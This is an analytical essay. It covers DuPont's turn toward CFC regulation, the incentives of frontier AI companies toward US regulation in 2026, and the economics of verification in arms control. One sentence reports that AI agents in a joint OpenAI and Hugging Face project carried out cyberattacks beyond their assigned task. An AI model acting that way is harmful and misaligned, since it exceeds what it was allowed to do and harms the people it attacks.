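Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and electronics cleaning. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which draws on interviews with DuPont officials. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation.

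DuPont resisted regulation for the next decade. It and other producers paid for several million dollars of research, and it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its restrictions from aerosols to other uses, and DuPont helped organise producers and major users into a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

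Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobbying was decisive, although it seems to fit Olson's theory of small groups. Public interest had faded after CFCs were removed from American spray cans, new scientific reports had lowered the forecast of ozone loss, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. As the threat of regulation receded, DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

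Then, in September 1986, DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFC production. It was still the dominant producer, so concentration cannot explain the change. Maxwell and Briscoe give three main reasons, all concerning what DuPont stood to gain or lose.

CFCs had become a poor business. After American manufacturers took them out of aerosols in the 1970s, CFC producers had too many factories. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer its large customers substantial discounts. A limit on production put less profit at risk than it would have in 1974.

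The threat of domestic regulation returned after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By mid-1986, EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had most reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of restrictions on aerosols, while European companies kept selling. An international limit would bind those competitors too, and DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that it would not give the European companies an advantage.

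DuPont also expected to do well in the market for substitutes. The new chemicals were hard to make and needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete, and profit margins would be higher. But customers would not pay more for a substitute while cheap CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create that market, by restricting CFCs.

Concentration helped bring CFC producers behind regulation. Fewer than half a dozen major producers expected to share the market for substitutes, and each planned to specialise in different chemicals, which would limit competition further. DuPont could also try to persuade the other companies to support regulation through the trade bodies it had used to fight it. A hundred small CFC makers would probably have had neither the money to develop substitutes nor much hope of profiting from them.

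DuPont's executives gave a different explanation, saying that the company had followed the science, and the record partly supports them. In 1986 its own scientists modelled the effects of rising production, concluded that it would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and recommended a cap, which senior managers accepted. Yet DuPont then supported a treaty that required cuts, while maintaining in public that the science justified a cap and no immediate reduction. This suggests that the evidence was not its only reason for supporting the treaty.

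A general change of heart about regulation doesn't explain DuPont's shift well either. In 1976 DuPont helped Congress draft a law on testing new chemicals, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a law making companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. It fought CFC rules throughout those years. Maxwell and Briscoe do think this habit of working with officials helped DuPont move quickly in 1986, once its interests had changed.

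The case shows that a dominant firm can switch from opposing a rule to backing it when the stakes change. The science and the politics changed along with the profits, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed all three. A full test of the interaction would also require a matching case of a dispersed industry that faced the same threat, but no such case exists.

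### A test for a proposed rule

The place to start is whether the rule would raise or lower the leading firms' expected profit. The right comparison is with the future they expect if they block it, which may be worse than the present. If p is the chance that blocking this rule leads to a harsher one, a firm should back the rule when

V(rule) > p × V(harsher rule) + (1 − p) × V(no rule)

where each V is the firm's expected profit in that situation.

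A hypothetical company in a position like DuPont's would earn 100 with no rule, 40 under a harsh national rule, and 80 under an international rule that also creates a market for its substitute. If the chance of a harsh national rule is 10%, the company can expect to earn 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94 by blocking the international rule, so it fights. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only 70 from blocking, so it backs the international rule, as it would at any chance above one in three.

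If competition has pushed the company's profit with no rule down to 85, it switches to backing the international rule once the chance of the harsh national rule passes one in nine, so a much weaker threat is enough. If the company has no substitute to sell and would earn only 30 under the international rule, it never switches, because it would earn more even under the harsh national rule. A threat of tougher regulation can therefore win a firm's support only if the rule on offer is better for the firm than the threatened one.

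Outsiders cannot see these numbers but can see some of what goes into them. For CFCs, the flat prices, the EPA's statements and the loss of market share to Europe were all visible by the summer of 1986. The advantage in substitutes was harder to judge. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, but it had made only limited progress.

The other thing to establish is whether the leading firms differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

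| What the largest firm expects | The other leading firms expect the same | The other leading firms expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| To lose from the rule | They resist together, and concentration makes this easier | The largest firm resists, and its rivals may back the rule |
| To gain from the rule | They back it together, perhaps because it keeps newcomers out | The largest firm backs the rule, and its rivals resist or bargain |

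The American software companies that fought export controls on encryption belong in the top left cell, since none of them had much to gain from the controls. The chemical industry has been in more than one cell. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the industry's trade association voluntarily improved its members' environmental performance to discourage regulation that would have raised costs across the industry. DuPont made the same kind of improvement to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs.

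Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for such differences, which allow coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A regulator facing a united industry can sometimes divide it, for example by setting a standard that one large firm already meets. The danger is that the firm will want the standard written around its own product.

The test should include an industry's users as well as its producers. Users of CFCs put up little resistance to limits on them because the chemicals made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. But where a rule would cost a few large customers a great deal, they can organise just as producers can.

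A judgment about whether a firm will fight or back a rule applies only to that rule, and only while the firm's expectations last. DuPont did not get all the profits it had hoped for. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from the restricted supply of CFCs. DuPont still urged the American government in 1991 to speed up the end of CFCs, which by then suited its commercial plans. But when environmental groups proposed banning many of the HCFCs, a family of substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand, the company argued against the proposal in Congress.

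## How concentration and stakes shape the industry's stance on AI rules

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, says they hold a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the other leading American developers. Whether an industry this small fights or backs a rule should depend on how much profit the rule puts at risk.

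### How few firms, and how much money

The industry looks less concentrated away from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI systems) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the hardware they use. But Epoch AI thinks the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A rule about training the most powerful American models therefore needs the cooperation of about five companies, while a rule about everything that runs on AI chips would have to cover many more.

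The money at stake has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized sales were $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's were about $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), though the two companies calculate the figure differently. Anthropic's seven founders hold shares worth roughly $150 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for data centres, by Fitzgerald's count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

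Rules differ greatly in how much of this they threaten. If audits cost Anthropic $80 million a year (an invented figure), they would take about a thousandth of its current sales. An order blocking its next model would be far worse, because the company would still owe its computing bills. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel would come to about $41 billion a year.

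The leading firms have spent much of their political money against one another, and some of their leaders have asked for a power to block models. Given the industry's concentration and stakes, one would instead expect the firms to accept audits and unite against any such power.

### Lobbying and the midterms

Federal lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The four companies in Fitzgerald's table spend that much on capital in just over an hour and a half. Newer companies are catching up on lobbying. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much.

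Election spending was larger. In February Anthropic gave $20 million, almost 13 times its lobbying spending for the quarter, to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules. The nonprofit works with super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its gift to public education about AI policy.

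The opposing network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It copied a cryptocurrency super PAC's approach of building a very large fund, punishing candidates who supported unwelcome rules and helping friendly ones in both parties. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, gives both networks' results in the November 2026 congressional elections, with two races still uncalled.

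| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; staff of AI companies |
| Aim | Light national rules in place of state ones | Stricter oversight, with state laws kept unless federal safeguards are adequate |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
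| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The difference in success rates (85% against 59%) mostly reflects which candidates the two networks chose to support. Leading the Future gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had said little about AI. Both networks also largely stopped spending after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

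Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, and people often credit Leading the Future's money with the result even though it was outspent. The victory also cost the group donations. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, later said he would not give again.

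By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new members include the architects of Colorado's and California's AI laws. By Olson's argument, a concentrated industry does best when few outsiders are watching, and many people are now watching AI.

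The industry can still block a law, which is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them, and Trump can veto those that pass. Opponents of regulation can therefore lose elections and still stop a bill, as long as they keep 41 senators or the president on their side.

### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so several states have written their own. New York's requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Industry groups object to the cost of following fifty different sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association,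 told a panel in December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

Federal preemption can set a floor, which lets states go further than the federal rule, or a ceiling, which does not. A company that expects strict state laws can gain from a weak federal ceiling even though it is a new regulation, just as DuPont came to back an international treaty when it expected strict American rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that technology firms have backed weak rules in this way before. When campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, Microsoft supported a Washington state law that prescribed optional audits.

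Congress has so far passed no law overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a larger bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. This pressure may have influenced Colorado. The state replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

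A draft bill in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though not how it is used. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic takes in about $220 million a day, so the fine for one violation would be less than half a percent of its daily sales. For the largest developers, this would have been a small cost in exchange for three years without new state rules on building AI.

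The industry's bargaining position has since worsened. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the draft, is reworking a successor called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. A Democratic House makes a federal ceiling harder to get, and the six additional state governments Democrats won make strict state laws more likely.

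### Rules that the leading firms asked for

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI was improving faster than safety work. He wanted outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to taking in evaluators, but Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right", and no company named a model it would delay.

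Seventeen days later, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The opinion piece in Common Dreams dismisses the accord as self-regulation that relies on the judgment of a handful of executives, and calls instead for independent monitoring and enforceable liability. The speed of the agreement fits the claim that a few firms can easily agree on a rule that places little burden on them. But it is poor evidence that they would keep a burdensome one, since a company can abandon a nonbinding commitment without breaking any law.

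Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went much further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
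- Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop models from passing set levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for these levels.

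The wait could be costly for a company that adopted it alone. Suppose it delayed Anthropic's growth by three months, and annualized sales would otherwise rise by $10 billion a month, as they did in October. Annualized sales would then be up to $30 billion lower. This is an upper limit, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models. If every competitor waited too, customers would have no better model to switch to, and most of those sales would only be delayed. A leading firm can therefore want the wait in law but refuse to adopt it alone, much as DuPont wanted limits on CFCs that also bound its European competitors.

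Other companies also wanted limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which laboratories would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Within the same year, Brockman had helped pay for the main campaign against strict rules and co-written this proposal. The positions are compatible if he opposes only state regulation, but they show that little about a company's politics can be inferred from its name.

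Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning shaping regulation to serve the firms it covers. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

### Sincere concern or raising rivals' costs

The companies may be making these requests because they believe that their products are dangerous and that none of them can safely slow down alone, or because they want rules that hurt competitors more than themselves. Some kinds of evidence can help distinguish these motives.

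| Evidence | If the concern is sincere | If the aim is to raise rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Whoever builds the most dangerous models | Small challengers as well |
| State laws and lawsuits | The firm wants to keep them | The firm wants the federal rule to replace them |
| Action before any law passes | The firm may bear some cost alone | The firm waits until the law binds its competitors |
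| Changes in its market position | Its stance stays the same | Its stance follows its profits |

Amodei's plan covers only frontier companies, so Sacks's point about small custom models mostly doesn't apply to it. The plan could still deter a challenger from reaching the frontier. The hypothetical $80 million audit bill would equal 16% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the June draft's $500 million revenue threshold.

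Amodei's positions on state laws and lawsuits in his November essay are fairly strong evidence of sincerity. In September, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had noted that he asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. He now says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to go further. A company seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes both passages.

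In September, Sacks proposed his own test, saying that if the leading companies are truly afraid, they can slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they do not, the public will know their aim was capture. A company that slows down alone gives some evidence that its fear is real, but one that keeps going may still be afraid and doubt that stopping would make anyone safer while less careful competitors continue. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding it did not meet safety standards. Both steps are real concessions, though modest ones. thezvi adds that the laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

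Anthropic's position has also been steady. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state laws in 2025, when the company's revenue was reportedly $4.6 billion, and he opposes a federal ceiling now that its sales are running at many times that. OpenAI proposed in 2025 that any federal requirements on AI companies be voluntary, but by late 2026 it wanted binding limits. New evidence of danger could explain the change. In one incident that alarmed the industry, AI agents in a joint project between OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. Fear of lawsuits and public anger could also explain it.

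Much of the other evidence fits both readings. Townhall points out that early investors in Anthropic also fund AI safety groups, but people who feared AI early might well do both. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which counts in favour of sincerity, but shareholders in a leading company also gain if regulation protects its lead. Anthropic's reputation for safety is also commercially useful. Amodei says many recruits joined because of it, and that competitors then copied the practices those recruits had praised.

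On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's concern is sincere, with commercial advantage as a welcome extra, but it is less clear for OpenAI. The companies' response to a bill that threatens them in particular would be a better test. If Anthropic's lobbyists privately tried to shorten the wait or narrow the liability that Amodei defends in public, the case for regulatory capture would be much stronger. So far there is no binding federal rule for them to weaken.

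Critics on the left accept much of the same account of the companies' incentives but want the opposite remedy. Brennan and colleagues fear that the rules will be too light to restrain anyone, while Sacks fears that they will be too heavy for startups. Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their bill gives the companies another reason to prefer a moderate law, but a weak one unless the bill looks likely to pass.

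### China as an argument against rules

Opponents of regulation argue that rules would help China, and they seldom say that rules would reduce their profits. Leading the Future says its mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In March, Sacks said that fifty state regimes could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Trump responded to the September call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

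A concentrated industry benefits from arguing that AI rules help China, because the argument presents a loss to companies as a loss to the country. A senator might hesitate to vote for a company's profits but not for staying ahead of a rival power. The argument has some merit, since a rule that slows American companies but not Chinese ones does shrink the American lead, by an amount that depends on the rule. Suppose the lead is nine months and a rule requires a three-month wait for each generation of models. The lead would be gone after three generations if American work stopped completely during each wait and Chinese companies lost no time. A requirement to report safety incidents would barely reduce the lead, yet lobbyists use the same argument against both kinds of rule.

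Companies also apply the argument about competition with China selectively. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports bills to tighten controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors at little cost to Anthropic. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Each company's view of what competition with China requires matches its commercial interest, so the argument deserves the most attention when it conflicts with the speaker's commercial interest.

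Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. An agreement that slowed both the United States and China would remove the objection that rules help China, but only if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

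## How to judge when verification decides the outcome

Some agreements last for decades without inspections, while many attempts to limit weapons have collapsed over disputes about inspection. If verifiability matters mainly between rivals, that would explain the difference. But most of the evidence comes from arms control, where nearly all the parties are rivals, so testing this explanation requires cases from other fields.

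### Deals without inspectors

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2% of its output, although rivals could have kept the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why such deals are rare is that each side fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state can dispel this fear by letting inspectors in. They built a model to work out when a deal can succeed without inspectors and why states so often refuse them.

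In the model, two states disagree over how to divide something, such as territory or influence, and one of them could secretly arm. In each period, the other state either takes costly action (an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own) or offers a division. The state that could arm then decides whether to try, at cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability l. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength to demand more. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability t. Without inspectors, t depends on spies, satellites and intercepted messages.

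A deal gives the first state a more generous division in return for not arming. If the other state catches it cheating, the two go back to what they would have done without a deal. A deal without inspectors is possible if

d[l + t(1 − l)]S ≥ −k + d·l·G

Here d is the discount factor, the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one. S is the surplus, how much better off the two states together are with the deal than without it. G is how much better off the cheater would be once armed than if the deal had simply ended. The left side is the largest reward the other state can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. A cheater loses the reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if it fails and is caught. The right side is the expected gain from one period of cheating.

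Suppose d = 0.95, l = 0.1, S = 2 and k = 0.05 (all invented). If nobody ever detects a failed attempt, t is 0 and the left side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19.

| Gain from being armed (G) | Expected profit from cheating (right side) | Detection needed (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0925 | None |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.53 |

When G is 1.5, the left side (0.19) exceeds 0.0925, so the deal holds without any detection. When G is 6, the left side has to rise by 0.33. Each unit of t adds 0.95 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.71, so t must be at least 0.33/1.71 = 0.19. Because arming takes ten periods on average, at that rate the other state would catch a persistent cheater nearly two times in three before it succeeded. Faster arming requires closer monitoring, so if l were 0.2, t would have to be at least 0.47 when G is 6.

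The table keeps S at 2 throughout, and on that assumption the results seem to confirm the claim, because detection is unnecessary when there is little to gain and essential when there is a lot. But in the appendix where Coe and Vaynman prove their results, S depends on G. When G is only 1.5, the other state would rather tolerate the arming than fight over it, so the deal saves only the cost of arming, which is 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.34. With so little to lose, the cheater must be monitored, and the required t is 0.20, about the same as when G is 6.

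A deal between mild rivals can work without detection if a cheater would also lose something else it values, such as trade, bringing the total at stake to about 1. Detection is also unnecessary if the gain from cheating is too small to tempt anyone, which in this example means a G below 0.53. The need for verification therefore depends on how the temptation to cheat compares with what a cheater would lose, and rivalry is only one influence on that balance.

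If both states can arm, the same surplus has to cover both states' temptation to cheat. With G at 6 for each and S still at 2, each state must detect the other's cheating with a probability of 0.50. But stopping two arms programmes probably saves more than stopping one, and if S doubles to 4, the required probability falls back to 0.19.

### What inspections give away

Inspectors can provide a high enough t when spies and satellites cannot. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspections, the other state would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

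Inspectors checking compliance also learn other things, such as where a base is weak and how many missiles the factory next door makes. Inspections that prove compliance may therefore reveal secrets useful to an opponent, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that they endanger the security of the country being inspected.

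A numerical example shows the ceiling. If the disputed good is worth 1 per period and d is 0.95, its whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose G is 6 and a conflict would leave the inspecting state with 13 and the inspected state with 5, destroying the other 2. The inspected state would have 11 if it were armed. It can always expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.05 = 5.55. The deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 14.45 for the inspecting state. If the inspectors' discoveries would raise the value of a conflict for the inspecting state from 13 to more than 14.45, it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses inspections even if it does not intend to cheat.

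How much verification conflicts with security depends on the technology and the country. Small things that a state can make quickly in many places, or that look like civilian goods, need more intrusive inspection. Inspection also harms security more if the sites hold other secrets, as weapons factories and military bases do, or if the country is generally closed. Inspectors would expose fewer secrets in a state with a free press and privately owned factories.

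### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq is the clearest case of a state that resisted inspection without having the weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension, because it had missed most of the biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Only intrusive inspections could have done so, but the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which guarded him as well as concealing the weapons programmes.

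Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive because the speakers were not addressing foreigners. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been a deal and no war. That is harder to accept, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam might not have wanted a deal that kept him in power.

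The interwar period allows a closer comparison, because the same great powers tried to limit several kinds of weapon at once. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt" about how many a country had. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspectors could monitor both. But Britain refused inspections at home because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan would learn from inspections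 about the defences of the Philippines.

The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, but states never agreed on limits for land or air forces. Ships also differ from armies in other ways, and one alternative explanation is that states wanted to limit offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence of this in the conference transcripts and British cabinet papers and found little.

During the Cold War, the superpowers' agreements tended to cover only what each side could observe without the other's help. The test ban treaty of the early 1960s banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because instruments could not always tell them from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union did accept on-site inspections in Antarctica under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, where they posed no threat to its military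 secrets. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors would see at home, not to inspection itself.

Public positions are less reliable evidence. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in 1980, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but their own government later concluded that it could not accept them. In the second round, which began in 1985, the United States proposed access to a single plant that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow. American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 without revealing the design of the SS-25. Soviet leaders decided that their military was mostly protecting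 its own inefficiency, and the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman think this turned a severe trade-off into a mild one. Knowing that the second round succeeded may have influenced their judgement, although the redesigned inspections did come before the treaty. Soviet attitudes were also changing for other reasons. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that Soviet leaders had feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system, and that this view shifted in the mid-1980s. The sensor and the political change arrived together, so their effects cannot be separated using this case alone.

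### Which weapons rivals can check

Coe and Vaynman chose three settings, while Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or as a vehicle for one in the modern era. They excluded components such as microprocessors, as well as support systems and manufacturing methods. That left 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed character over time.

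They scored each episode on two features. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how fast one can turn into the other. When distinguishability is low, a deal needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on cost. High integration makes inspections more dangerous, because an inspector who sees one drone factory may learn about many other drones.

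| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology. States agreed limits on both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States agreed limits on many, without inspections or with restricted ones. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles. States agreed limits on the first three. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology from 1970. States agreed only a ban on biological weapons, with poor verification. |

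Rivals can manage when only one of the features is unfavourable, as nuclear technology shows. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellites can find the plant but cannot show what it is for. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. States could tolerate them because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb made an attack less likely.

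Both features are unfavourable for biological weapons. The laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, and they are everywhere. States banned biological weapons without an effective way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret programme. Even after that programme was discovered, the United States rejected routine inspections during the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence research. Chemical weapons fall in between, because armies use them narrowly but chemical plants are common. Chemical manufacturers pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

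The pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker support than 29 episodes might suggest. The most favourable group has only two members, and in the six-episode group, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles don't test the theory because states had other reasons not to want limits. Vaynman and Volpe also set politics aside by assumption and scored the cases themselves. More importantly for the claim about rivalry, the parties were military rivals in nearly every episode, so the study is good evidence that verifiability matters between rivals but can't show that it matters less between friends. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that military AI will join the five hard cases also applies only to rivals.

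### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

Most of the politics were the same in two sets of talks between the superpowers. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles on each side. American intelligence had found most of the major Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet Union launched satellites and long-range missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans asked for extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

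By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had diverged. Missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, in 1972.

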